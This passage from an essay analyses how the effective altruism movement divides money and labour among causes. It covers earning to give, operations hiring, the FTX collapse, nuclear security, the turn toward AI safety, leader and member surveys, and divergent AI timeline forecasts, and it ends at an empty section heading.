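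Not everyone accepted the advisers' new estimate. A month after MacAskill's post, Wildeford (2015) suggested in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people should earn* that about half the movement should earn to give, and perhaps as many as 80%. He argued that each person working at the movement's organisations created enough opportunities for donors to justify a higher ratio.

The right share of members earning to give depends heavily on how much money comes from elsewhere. Suppose the community has 1,000 members, a charity post costs $100,000 a year, and a person earning to give donates $50,000 a year. With no other donors, 667 members must earn to give to pay the other 333. If a foundation gives $80 million a year, about 133 are enough to pay the other 867. MacAskill's reasons were largely of this kind. Good Ventures intended to spend most of a fortune of several billion dollars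 over the next 30 to 40 years, and AI safety research had gone from obscurity to receiving millions of dollars from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. The best advice probably changed because the money had arrived, so the change doesn't show that the people who followed the old advice had been wrong.

By August 2016, a little over a year after his post, MacAskill was worried that the correction would go too far. Only 10% of the people at EA Global, the movement's main conference, planned to earn to give in the long term, which was below his own figure of 15%. He reminded people thinking of switching to direct work that others were switching too, so a surplus of donors might vanish within two years. Charities could also find uses for more money, for instance by paying salaries closer to the market rate. Major funders might change their priorities, and independent donors would be a useful hedge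 against that. He wrote that he wouldn't be very surprised if in a few years the advisers were again telling people that the movement was short of money.

Later surveys show no steady trend, partly because the question kept changing:

| Year | Who answered | Share earning to give |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Members who indicated a career | 34.1% |
| 2016 | People at EA Global, about their long-term plan | 10% |
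| 2019 | Members, who could choose several careers | 37.8% |
| 2022 | Members, who chose one main strategy | 10.2% |
| 2024 | Members, who chose one main strategy | 15% |

The 2019 figure does not show that the new advice had failed. Rethink Charity reports that 709 people chose earning to give that year, but only 283 of them, 15% of everybody who named a career, chose nothing else. The share for whom it was the main plan must lie between 15% and 37.8%, so the data are compatible with a large fall since 2014 and with none.

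A plan to earn to give doesn't always produce much money either. In a comment on *Are enough EAs earning to give?* (Tremlett, 2025), one of the survey's researchers examined donations from 2020. The median person who reported earning to give had donated 4.58% of their income, or $2,000. Among those who had joined the movement between 2009 and 2014, when the idea was most prominent, the median was around 20% of income and nearer $20,000. The gap may partly reflect age, since older people earn more, and the departure of early members who gave little. Still, the first wave is hard to dismiss as a mistake if the people who remain from it give about ten times as much as the typical person who reports earning to give.

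By early 2024 money was short again, as MacAskill had thought possible. Todd had by then talked to more than 25 people, mostly senior managers and researchers working on catastrophic risks, and concluded that earning to give was more valuable than it had been a couple of years earlier. In 2025 several members in Tremlett's debate thought 15% was too few.

### Operations staff

In *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism*, Todd and Duda (March 2018) argued that operations roles were among the most valuable the community could offer. Operations staff run an organisation's finances, hiring, offices and events. People can learn this work on the job, so the supply of operations staff could respond much faster than the supply of people with doctorates.

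About two years later, in 2020, 80,000 Hours added a note to the article saying that the need for more people in operations was "somewhat less" than it had been. It gave as reasons that more members had become interested in operations, employers were finding it easier to hire from outside the community, and several recent searches had succeeded. Vacancies had also become fewer and more competitive.

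Many people were competing for jobs of all kinds at the movement's organisations in 2019. In Rethink Charity's analysis of that year's survey, 607 respondents had applied for such a job or were planning a career in one but had never had one, and only 207 worked in one at the time. Of those who answered a question about what kept them from getting more involved, 23% said such jobs were too hard to get. Half of the respondents who named a career path named only one.

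These figures cover all jobs, and operations was still in demand. When CEA and 80,000 Hours asked leaders in 2019 what skills their own organisations would need over the next five years, operations came second with 8.9% of the answers, just behind general research. Only 11% of the surveyed members who listed their experience had three years in operations. There may have been too few experienced operations staff and too many new ones.

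Employers' experiences also varied a lot. One person who hired operations staff during and after the campaign had never noticed a shortage, and remembered more than 50 applications worth looking at for a job in about 2018 and later more than 100 for a typical job. If applicants' ability follows a bell curve and the employer can pick out the best one, the best of 50 applicants is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the typical applicant, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above. The second 50 applicants therefore add about a ninth as much to the expected ability of the best applicant as the first 50.

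They also take up applicants' time. If 100 people each spend 20 hours on forms, interviews and trial tasks, one vacancy takes about a year of full-time work. One applicant, who decided to try for these jobs after a CEA event about operations, spent about five months of 2018 applying.

A shortage can end for reasons other than an advertisement. Some employers had probably been looking only among committed effective altruists, and when they widened the search they found enough good people. The shortage also returned for at least some of them. The later note on 80,000 Hours' *Operations management* says its broad points still hold because funding for the movement's organisations grew in 2021 and 2022. Other members reported that the need was as severe as ever, and the recruiter who had never noticed a shortage then conceded that many groups seemed to be struggling.

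This was at most a small and brief overshoot. The advice seems to have been right when 80,000 Hours published it, and the organisation added a note updating it within two years. But the note didn't reach everyone who had read the original article, and readers couldn't tell from either how many people were already acting on the advice.

### The FTX Future Fund

The growth in funding in 2021 and 2022 came partly from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had chosen his career in order to earn to give. When the FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022, it planned to give at least $100 million that year to projects meant to improve the long-term future, and said it could give up to $1 billion. The higher figure is slightly below Moore's estimate of the whole movement's giving in 2024.

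By the end of June the fund had committed about $132 million. In November customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, the exchange went bankrupt, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that they would probably be unable to honour many of the grants they had promised. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed CEA and 80,000 Hours, later agreed to return nearly $27 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023.

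The collapse was caused by a crime, and the money would have vanished whether the grants were good or bad. It was therefore not a correction of overshoot, in which donors decide that the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. Yet the boom did push people and money out of balance. In the example of 1,000 members, if the foundation that gives $80 million a year closes, the 133 people still earning to give can pay for only 67 posts, and 800 people lose theirs. None of them has misjudged which cause matters most, though they may have been wrong to rely on the same donor.

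MacAskill had warned in 2016 that a community dependent on one donor or a few would be in "a very precarious position". He later advised the Future Fund. Earning to give, the hedge he had recommended, was the main strategy of only 10.2% of surveyed members in 2022, when the movement needed it, and of 5.7% of highly engaged members.

Herding may explain some of effective altruists' trust in FTX. People who accepted its money could see that others they respected had done the same, and few of them could examine the company's accounts. But professional investors also trusted FTX and lost large sums.

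Money from the boom had also funded recruitment. People told Todd in early 2024 that there had been a recent influx of junior people interested in AI safety, and he thought the main shortage might again be of mentors and managers. The number of people completing the movement's survey fell from 3,567 in 2022 to 2,078 in 2024. That may mean many recruits had left, although the number of responses also depends on how widely the organisers advertised the survey.

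The collapse left Open Philanthropy even more dominant. Todd guessed that $1 billion in a separate foundation might be worth several times as much as the same sum added to Open Philanthropy's funds. One reader objected that this could be true only if Open Philanthropy chose its grants very badly or failed to spread its bets. Todd replied that if the community has about $20 billion to allocate, a second opinion that made its decisions 10% better would be worth $2 billion. He added that people are reluctant to build careers that depend on a handful of decision-makers. Another reader thought he was too optimistic, because a foundation with $1 billion would spend it over many years, and Open Philanthropy would respond by letting the newcomer fund some of the grants it would otherwise have made itself. This funging between foundations would cancel part of the gain.

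### Climate change, mental health and nuclear risk

Between the 2018 and 2020 surveys, members came to think that climate change, mental health and nuclear security deserved more resources. By 2024 they rated all three lower again, and climate change and mental health had their lowest ratings on record. The survey team suggests several causes of the 2020 peak, including the pandemic, the state of the economy, a high point in the movement's funding, and the war in Ukraine.

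The war can't have caused the peak, because Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022. The war fits better with an earlier report on the 2022 survey, which links it to a large rise in concern about nuclear security between 2020 and 2022. Concern may have risen until 2022 and then fallen below its 2020 level, which would reconcile the two reports on nuclear risk, but no similar explanation works for climate change or mental health. The researchers also say that FTX and related events reduced the available funds from 2021 onwards, which is at least a year too early.

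A more basic reason not to treat this as a boom is that respondents rated each cause separately on a five-point scale, so they could raise all their ratings at once. Ratings for most causes did peak together in 2020, but causes can't all increase their share of money or people at the same time. A general rise in ratings may mean that respondents wanted more resources for everything, or that different people answered.

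A change in the mix of respondents could also explain part of the fall. Less engaged members rate climate change and mental health higher than highly engaged members do. Suppose the average rating for climate change is 3.6 among the less engaged and 2.8 among the highly engaged. If the highly engaged share of respondents then rises from 50% to 65%, the overall average falls by 0.12 without anybody changing their mind. The number of respondents has fallen by more than two-fifths since 2022, and the researchers suspect that less engaged members are less likely to take part.

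So the ratings show only a wave of concern. Calling it overshoot would require evidence that people moved into climate or mental health work around 2020 and would have done more good elsewhere.

### Nuclear security as undershoot

Too few people or dollars can do as much harm as too many. The MacArthur Foundation, for years one of the largest private funders of work on nuclear weapons, decided in 2021 to wind down that programme. Other donors could have taken its departure as a reason to enter, since the field's experts and institutions already existed. Todd's impression in 2024 was that nuclear security received almost no money from effective altruists, and perhaps only about $30 million a year from all philanthropists.

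The $30 million in philanthropic funding for nuclear security was less than a fifth of the $157 million that Coefficient Giving spent on technical AI safety research in 2025. If doubling the funding did as much good in either field, the next dollar would do about five times as much good in nuclear security. A donor who would rather give that dollar to AI safety has to think that doubling its funding would do more than five times as much good. Many effective altruists do think so, but it isn't obvious. Governments also spend heavily on nuclear weapons policy, so an extra philanthropic dollar may do less good than the $30 million figure suggests, unless philanthropists pay for work that governments won't.

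Another reader asked Todd why Open Philanthropy didn't double the funding for nuclear security, which would have taken only a tiny share of its budget. Todd wasn't sure that this was a mistake, and he leaned towards thinking that AI and engineered pandemics were more pressing. He also pointed out that a large funder has limited staff, so making small grants in an unfamiliar field leaves them less time for large grants in a field they know. He thought nuclear security would suit medium-sized donors who were willing to specialise.

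Effective altruists disagree about how much is at stake in nuclear war. One estimated the yearly chance that it causes human extinction at about 1/800,000 of the figure he inferred from comments by Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*. Others think the greater danger is a collapse from which civilisation never fully recovers. With estimates this far apart, some donors will see a severe shortage of funding and others will think the field has about as much money as it should.

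The community fills staff shortages more easily than funding gaps. Applicants arrive within two years of an organisation announcing that it is short of staff. But when a foundation leaves a field, someone else with tens of millions of dollars has to decide to replace it, and effective altruism has very few such people.

### The turn to AI

The signal for the most recent move was unusually public. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, and a week later the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of new technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. In May the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

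Less than a year later, Todd found a big increase in the number of people working on AI safety. Some were new to the field and some had moved from other work. He guessed that more than 60% of the movement's resources for catastrophic risks were going to AI or to problems it creates, such as its use in making biological weapons. 80,000 Hours, which had built its reputation on comparing causes, announced in 2025 that it would concentrate on AI.

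*Against the overwhelming importance of AI Safety* introduces a series of essays arguing that the case for prioritising AI safety rests on arguments few people have examined closely, and that grant money should move back towards global health and animal welfare. On this view, AI can be important without being overwhelmingly the most important cause.

Another objection would apply even if the ranking were right. Organisations that used to introduce people to effective altruism now often recruit them directly into AI safety, and some recruits have never compared it with malaria or factory farming. If the field grew too large, these recruits would be badly placed to notice, and few would want to leave for another cause. A reader of one such critique described how this could happen unintentionally, as an organisation hires outsiders for their expertise and connections, its priorities shift a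 little, and the staff who cared most about catastrophic risk leave. Such selective staying would make a mistake harder to reverse.

Defenders reply that the risk has grown faster than the field. This argument is valid, but whether it applies depends on how much a person's estimate of the risk has risen. If returns are logarithmic, the next person does as much good as before when both the number of people working on a problem and its apparent importance triple. Suppose the field has tripled since 2022, and Nadia has raised her estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 10%. By her estimate, the next person does about two-thirds more good than in 2022. Her colleague Omar has put the chance at 10% all along, so for him the next person does a third as much good as before.

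Yet Nadia and Omar agree about how likely the catastrophe is today, and both can count the people in the field, so they should give the next graduate the same advice. How fast the risk and the field have grown explains why people moved. Whether the next person should follow them depends on how much good doubling the field would do now, compared with doubling the work on other causes.

What Todd heard in his conversations supported the defenders on that question, at least in early 2024. Donors had less money than before and far more AI safety projects were seeking it, so the next grant was worth more. The people he spoke to also found it harder than in the past to name badly neglected causes or skills, as one would expect if the allocation had improved. But most of them had come to events about catastrophic risk, so they were less likely than some others to say that malaria was neglected.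 They did see gaps within AI. Todd thought the community might be paying too much attention to systems escaping human control and too little to misuse and concentration of power.

Early evidence was against the claim, sometimes made by critics, that attention to extinction takes resources from the harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. In August 2023, after that spring's warnings about extinction, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against such bias, compared with $570,000 in 2021. Those grants came from outside the movement, though, and a funder who divides a fixed budget between AI, animals and global health can give more to one only by giving less to the others.

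Competition for jobs is the strongest sign of crowding. *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, a post on the movement's forum, complains that every vacancy on the 80,000 Hours job board seems to attract hundreds of people with excellent credentials. The writer asks how a cause can be short of people when its jobs are so hard to get, and argues that if the reason is that organisations can't manage more staff, funders should pay to train managers.

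One of Tremlett's commenters drew a different conclusion from the same queues, that more applicants should earn to give. Another commenter in the debate said nearly every funder they had talked to thought there weren't enough exciting projects to fund. Both could be right if the field has plenty of applicants and a fair amount of money but few people able to start and run something new. An additional applicant would then achieve little, while an additional founder would achieve a great deal, so whether AI safety is overcrowded would depend on which role a person could fill.

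More money may be coming. According to the commenter who spoke to the funders, some effective altruists who joined AI companies early are now worth far more than $100 million each. Davis, Greig and colleagues (2025), in *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs*, expected many new major donors to start exploring effective giving in 2026, but did not say how these donors had made their money. The third wave of donors that Moore expects includes people enriched by AI companies.

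If these donors fund AI safety, they could relieve the shortage of projects or only raise the pay of the few people who can run them. Relying on them could also leave the movement vulnerable, as it was in 2022, because a fall in the value of AI companies would hit many of these donors at once. Some members object to the source of the money. One argued in Tremlett's debate that helping to build these companies may have done enough harm to cancel out all the good effective altruism has done.

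The new donors will need advice on which causes to support, and fewer organisations now compare causes. Davis and colleagues run Rethink Priorities, which describes itself as one of the last to do so, though it was seeking funding and had reason to stress how rare its work was. In 2026 it planned to study how far beliefs about AI timelines should override everything else. It sought $825,000 to expand its research comparing causes, about half of 1% of what Coefficient Giving spent on technical AI safety in 2025, so the research is cheap compared with the spending it might correct.

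## What surveyed members want and where the money and people go

Until more research of that kind exists, donors can at least find out how the movement's members would divide its resources. Every year since 2016, CEA has held an invitation-only meeting of people who run, fund or advise the movement's organisations, and it has often asked attendees what percentage should go to each cause. Rethink Priorities has asked ordinary members similar questions. Nobody keeps full accounts of where the money and people actually go, so those figures are estimates, and some depend heavily on a single guess.

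### What leaders and members would choose

In 2019 the organisers asked what share of resources each cause should get over the next five years. They told people to think of the resources as some of Open Philanthropy's money, possible gifts from other large donors, and the work of the thousand or so most engaged members. Of the 56 people they asked, 33 answered. Later surveys had different wording and categories, so these averages are only roughly comparable:

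| Date | Who answered | AI | All long-term causes | People alive today | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | 33 leaders | – | 54% | 11% (global health only) | 10% (farm animals only) |
| 2020 | Leaders | 28% | 50% | 9% (global poverty only) | 8% |
| August 2023 | 38 leaders | 47% | 74% | 14% | 12% |
| December 2023 to January 2024 | About 600 members | 23% | 39% | 30% | 24% |
| 2024 | 25 leaders | 27% | 45% | 23% | 24% |
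| 2024 | Up to 2,078 members | – | 35% | 37% | 24% |

Elsey and Moss report in *EA Survey* that the 600 surveyed members allocated, on average, 29.7% to global health and development, 23.2% to AI risk, 18.7% to farm animals, 16.0% to other threats to humanity's survival and 5.1% to wild animals. The 25 leaders in 2024 allocated 26.8% of the movement's money to AI, 15.7% to global health, 14.7% to farm animals, 10.2% to building the movement and related communities, and 8.2% to biosecurity.

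Leaders and members disagree most about global health, for which members want nearly twice as much as leaders do, but they agree about animals. Between 2019 and 2024, the average shares leaders wanted for global health and farm animals each rose by five to six percentage points, while their average for AI hardly changed.

The published averages from the 2024 survey of members are about 37% for people alive today, 35% for long-term causes, 24% for animals and 10% for everything else. These add up to 106%, so at least one of them must be too high.

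### Money and labour in 2019

The most detailed estimate of how money and people are actually split among causes is Benjamin Todd's, for 2019. For the money, he averaged Open Philanthropy's grants over three years, because it makes large grants at irregular intervals. He added about $100 million that GiveWell had moved from other donors and guesses for smaller sources, for a total of $416 million a year. For the people, he divided an estimated 2,360 or so highly engaged members according to what similar respondents to the 2019 survey said they worked on.

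Global health had 44% of the money and 6% of the people, while AI had 10% of the money and 18% of the people. This mismatch needn't be a mistake. David Manheim pointed out that global health already has a huge workforce outside the movement, so it can use extra money without employing many effective altruists. Research into which causes matter most, however, has almost no outside workforce to hire from.

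To combine money and people, Todd valued a year of each person's work at $100,000, a figure he thought could be wrong by a factor of ten. One commenter urged $400,000. They guessed that more than 20 people in direct work could each earn over $10 million a year if they tried, and were presumably doing something more valuable. Those 20 people's work would be worth over $200 million a year, nearly as much as Todd's total for everybody. Todd agreed that the figure was very uncertain and that a few extreme cases determine the average.

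Reworking his estimate with the higher figure changes the picture a good deal:

| Cause | Leaders' ideal in 2020 | Actual share, labour at $100,000 | Actual share, labour at $400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global poverty | 9% | 30% | 17.5% |
| AI | 28% | 13% | 16% |
| Building the movement, research into causes, and rationality | 23% | 18% | 28% |
| Animal welfare | 8% | 12% | 11% |
| Biosecurity | 9% | 8% | 6% |
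| Other global catastrophic risks | 4% | 5% | 8% |

Movement-building goes from getting too little to getting too much. But another commenter noted that many of the people counted there are volunteers who run local groups part-time, and suggested halving their number. If labour is worth $400,000 and only 450 people work full-time on movement-building, its share is about 17%, which is again too little.

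AI's shortfall depends less on how much a year's work is assumed to be worth. If it were worth $490,000, AI's share would equal global poverty's. However valuable the work, though, AI's share could never exceed 18%, the proportion of people who work on it, which is still ten points below what the leaders wanted. Global poverty's share would fall to the 9% the leaders wanted only if a year's work were worth about $1.9 million.

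The leaders' valuations of staff suggest that $100,000 is too low. In 2024 Rethink Priorities asked how much money would compensate an organisation for leaving a role empty. The average answer was about $272,000 for a junior role and $1.45 million for a senior one. However, those averages are well above the typical answer, the question didn't specify a period, and respondents found it among the hardest in the survey. The number of people matters as much as the value placed on each. Todd had elsewhere put the most engaged group at about 1,000. With 1,000 people valued at $400,000 each, global poverty's share would be about 25% and AI's about 14%.

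The gap was proportionally widest for what Todd called broad longtermism, which includes improving how institutions make decisions and reducing the risk of war between great powers. Leaders in 2020 wanted 9% of resources to go to it, and he thought it got 1% at most. He knew of no donor in the movement who gave it more than $1 million a year, and he estimated that fewer than 100 people worked on it. Even if each person's work is worth $400,000 a year, that is under 3%. Todd wanted more people to enter the area mainly to find out whether it deserved much more.

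### Money since 2019

Missing records make these figures hard to update. The first version of *Historical EA funding data* (2025) combined the main funders' published grants and concluded that the movement's giving had fallen steadily since 2022. Readers pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing up to half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. Doubling GiveWell's grants from the first half of the year had produced an estimate of about $195 million, but GiveWell expected to grant $350 million. A revised version added the missing sources and withdrew the conclusion. Because funders often publish grants late, giving will tend to appear to fall in the latest year of such a dataset.

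Moore relied on what organisations reported to him, and his estimate for 2025 is the most complete. He made the division between causes with the help of an AI model and calls it rough:

| Source of the money | Total in 2025 | Global health | Global catastrophic risks | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | About $1 billion | 35% | 50% | 10% |
| GiveWell | About $490 million | 100% | none | none |
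| Everyone else | About $490 million | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Whole movement | About $2 billion | 50% | 30% | 10% |

The share of funding that went to catastrophic risks rose from about 20% in 2024 to about 30% in 2025. Among funders other than Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, the share fell from 30% to 20%, but those funders gave more in total, so they spent about $100 million on these risks in both years. Nearly all the growth came from Coefficient Giving, which supplied about five-sixths of the $600 million that went to these risks in 2025. The movement's turn towards AI was much broader among people than among donors.

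Global health had 44% of the money in Todd's estimate for 2019 and about 50% in Moore's for 2025. These figures don't support the claim critics sometimes make that money which used to buy malaria nets now pays for AI research. Todd had hoped that growth in the other causes would bring global health's share down to its target without any cut to its budget. The other causes did grow roughly fourfold, but global health grew more than fivefold. Moore counted more organisations than Todd did, which exaggerates both increases.

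The share of catastrophic-risk money that goes to AI is uncertain. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller grantmaker concerned with humanity's long-term survival, recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations in 2025. One reader of its grants looked up what each organisation did and estimated that about 86% of the money went to AI, though the figure could be between 82% and 89% because some organisations work in several areas. Biosecurity got about 7% and all other catastrophic risks less than 1%. In earlier years the fund spread its money more widely, including on nuclear risk.

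Coefficient Giving is far larger and publishes a firm figure only for technical AI safety research, to which it gave $157 million in 2025. Adding the Survival and Flourishing Fund's AI grants gives about $186 million, or 9% of the movement's money, as a minimum for AI. If all the money for catastrophic risks went to AI, its share would be 30%. Leaders in 2024 wanted AI to get 27% of the money, and members wanted it to get 23% of resources. Both figures fall between 9% and 30%, so the funding data don't show whether AI gets less money than members want.

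Moore's total omits a fund for AI safety that probably moved more than $10 million. He also counts only money sent to charities that an impact-focused evaluator has recommended or funded. He therefore includes $180 million of the roughly $300 million moved in 2025 by Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give.

### People and money together

In the 2024 survey, 631 people said which causes they worked on, and many named more than one. AI received 27% of the answers, movement-building 20%, global health 12%, animal welfare 12%, biosecurity 9% and other threats to humanity's survival 7%. In 2019, AI received 18% and global health 6%, but the 2019 figures cover only the most engaged respondents and use different categories. Labour has moved towards AI, and global health may have gained people too.

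Todd's method can then give a rough figure for 2025, assuming that the movement's labour consists of the 2,700 people whom CEA counts as making significant contributions, and that they divide among causes in the same proportions as the survey answers. Moore rounds animals' share of the money to 10%, but his figures for Coefficient Giving and the other funders imply about $150 million, or 7.5%, which is the share used here.

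| | Money only | With labour at $100,000 | With labour at $400,000 | Members' ideal | Leaders' ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 50% | 45% | 37% | 37% | 23% |
| Long-term causes | 30% | 32% | 35% | 35% | 45% |
| Animals | 7.5% | 8% | 9% | 24% | 24% |

If a year of labour is worth $400,000, the movement's division between people alive today and the long-term future is almost exactly what its members want. The match is partly luck, because the ideals and the estimates put movement-building in different categories. Still, members who complain that the movement has abandoned the poor for AI, or the reverse, can't easily appeal to the average member's wishes. Leaders who think long-term causes should get nearly half have a stronger case. Only about 43% of the answers about work named a long-term cause, so no value of labour would bring the share up to what they want.

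In every version of the estimate, animals get less than half of what either group wants. The estimate probably leaves out some people who work on animal causes, because staff at large animal charities often don't think of themselves as effective altruists. One person with experience of these charities guessed that under 10% of the staff at many of the bigger ones read or discuss anything from the movement except its work on animals, and that far fewer fill in its survey. But the money alone is well short of what either group wants, and the shortfall was there before the latest surveys. An advocate who raises funds for animal charities made the same complaint in January 2026, using a figure of about 7%.

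### Everybody's second choice

One reason may be that animals are many people's second choice. Imagine 100 members with equal budgets who would each like the movement to divide its resources as follows:

| Members | AI | Global health | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 who put AI first | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| 45 who put global health first | 15% | 60% | 25% |
| 10 who put animals first | 20% | 20% | 60% |
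| Average of all 100 | 36% | 36% | 28.5% |

If each member gives everything to their own first choice, animals get 10%, a little over a third of what the average member wants. This can happen even when everyone is sincere, because members answer a question about the whole portfolio but give according to their own ranking of causes. A member who used the portfolio approach would see that animals were getting less than the 25% that even the other camps favour, and would give to animals until the gap closed.

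Another possible explanation is that people who eat meat find the cause uncomfortable. Fundraisers also say that donors respond more readily to poor people than to chickens. The simplest explanation is that most survey respondents don't control much money. A comparison that includes Coefficient Giving's budget largely compares members' preferences with those of one couple and their advisers.

Closing the gap would also be difficult. To bring animals up to 24% of the money without cutting any other cause, donors would have to give them about $430 million more a year, nearly quadrupling the present sum. If returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar would then do about a quarter as much good for animals as it does now. Members who name 24% in a survey may not have considered this drop.

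### What an average share means

A survey average combines the views of people who disagree, so it may be an allocation that none of them thinks is best. The 25 leaders in 2024 wanted anywhere from about 5% to 45% for AI and 5% to 40% for global health. Elsey and Moss found that members split into two camps on whether effects on the very long-term future matter most, with relatively few in between.

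Averaging also ignores how much each camp thinks is at stake. Suppose half the members think doubling the work on malaria would do 9 units of good and doubling the work on AI would do 1, while the other half think the figures are 100 and 900. If returns are logarithmic, the first half want 90% for malaria and the second half want 10%, so the average is 50%. A donor who thinks each half is equally likely to be right would expect 54.5 units from doubling the work on malaria and 450.5 from doubling the work on AI, and would give malaria only 11%. Many people would refuse to let whoever claims the highest stakes decide the split, but they would need a reason from outside the survey to prefer 50%.

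The gap between a cause's actual and ideal shares also doesn't show how much good the next dollar would do, because a cause can be below its ideal share when nobody has found good projects to fund. One reader of Todd's estimate thought this was true of most causes outside global health at the time. The reader, who admitted to setting a higher bar for long-term projects than many others, doubted that donors should move money from bednets to a fund for such projects without studying its past grants. Todd gave the comparison of shares only a minor role in choosing a career. He thought it was more important to consider whether particular opportunities were above the bar, but he advised anyone undecided between global health and an under-supplied cause to choose the latter.

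### Spending outside the movement, and savings

Todd left out the Gates Foundation and other donors who don't explicitly give as effective altruists, because including them would have added billions of dollars for global health, pandemics and climate change. That is reasonable for describing how the movement divides its own resources, but the best way to divide them depends on what outsiders spend. Leaders may have wanted only 9% for global poverty in 2020 because governments and foundations already gave so much to it.

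If outsiders then cut their spending on a cause, the movement's ideal share for it should rise, and an allocation that looks further from the old ideal may be closer to the new one. GiveWell doubled the money it moved in 2025, a year of large cuts to foreign aid, though Moore was unsure how much of the increase was due to the cuts. The surveys all took place before 2025, so part of global health's apparent surplus may be a sensible response to cuts that the respondents didn't know about.

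Savings also complicate the comparison. Yearly grants measure what donors spend, but people asked about resources may also count money that donors are holding for later. Suppose a movement has $5 billion for global health and $15 billion for long-term causes. If it spends 20% of the health money and 5% of the rest each year, global health gets $1 billion of the $1.75 billion spent, or 57%, although it has only 25% of the wealth. Todd thought something like this was happening in 2019, when global health was ready to use money and the other causes were still building organisations that could. On average, the leaders Rethink Priorities surveyed in 2024 wanted the movement to spend about 12% of its money each year, but their answers ranged from 5% to 25%.

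### Who the leaders are

The 2023 leaders allocated 74% to long-term causes and the 2024 leaders allocated 45%. Some of the difference comes from the questions, because the 2023 survey asked whom the movement's work should ultimately benefit, so people had to assign movement-building to a cause. The wording can't explain much of the difference, since the 2024 leaders left only about 8% outside the main categories. Either many leaders changed their minds within a year or the organisers invited different people. CEA chose the 2024 guests with a particular focus on branding and funding decisions.

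The guest list also affected earlier results. Of the 33 people who answered in 2019, six worked for Open Philanthropy and four for the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied threats to humanity's survival. GiveWell was not on the published list of organisations. The organisers accepted that the meeting leaned towards long-term causes.

In *New data suggests the 'leaders'' priorities represent the core of the community*, Todd argued that the gap between leaders' and members' priorities mattered less than critics thought. Among members who rated their own engagement five out of five in the 2019 survey, 48% named a long-term cause as the most important and 24% named a cause that helps people or animals now. The leaders wanted to give these groups of causes 54% and 24% of resources. Todd concluded that the leaders represented the most engaged 1,000 to 2,000 people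 fairly well, and that the real division was between this core group and newer members.

Todd acknowledged that asking members for their top cause is different from asking how they would divide resources. If every member wanted 55% for AI and 45% for malaria, 100% of them would name AI as the top cause. Denise, a reader, raised a more serious objection, that the match could arise because people who disagreed with the leaders had left. Todd answered that the leaders would still represent those who remained.

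Denise also said she might seem to have been converted. She was fairly agnostic about long-term causes and had put the community's preferences ahead of her own. Leaders may do the same. In 2023 they rated how far their organisations' priorities ended up deferring to Open Philanthropy, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally). The average was 4.4, compared with 2.1 for CEA.

This makes the comparison partly circular. If leaders take their view of the ideal allocation from the largest funder, which supplies half the money, the ideal and actual allocations will look similar whether or not either is right. In 2024 leaders wanted 45% for long-term causes, which is closer to Coefficient Giving's 50% than to the movement's 30%. This suggests, but does not show, that leaders defer to the funder, because its staff attend the meetings and may have persuaded the others with good arguments.

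Participants in 2024 also had only 30 minutes for the whole survey, which included questions about the value of hires and the ideal number of newsletter subscribers. Two wrote afterwards that they had felt rushed, and Rethink Priorities warned readers against deferring too much to the results.

One commenter on these surveys proposed asking people how much good the next dollar would do in each cause compared with an unrestricted gift to GiveWell. The answers would bear directly on where to give, and organisers could check them for consistency, as a 2024 participant suggested. Someone who thinks a dollar does three times as much good in AI as in global health, and twice as much in global health as for animals, should say it does six times as much in AI as for animals. If they say it does only twice as much, others shouldn't defer to their figures yet.

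## Specialising by belief about AI timelines

Effective altruists disagree about how much of their resources should go to AI partly because they disagree about when it will transform the world. Two of them may share the same values and agree about how much good AI safety work would do if AI transformed the world in 2030, but they will still divide resources differently if only one expects it to happen that soon.

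### How far apart the forecasts are

In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its AI 2027 scenario, moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). AI reaches this milestone when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Two months later the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, reported that its experts' median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

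These experts were forecasting a much more demanding milestone. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives their definition as AI that outperforms professionals in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs. Someone could consistently expect an automated coder in 2028 and AGI in 2050. A fairer comparison uses Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Early in 2026, his median for that was 2030, according to Toby Ord in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, so the gap was still about 20 years.

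In November METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They use the term for AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

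Other forecasters moved less. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a superhuman researcher in 2027 is slightly less likely than not, and worries that some people are overreacting. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that human-level AI was five to ten years away, but his estimate is now 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Ord told Wiblin in August that his median was still 2038, though he couldn't rule out the next nine months.

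### What the date changes

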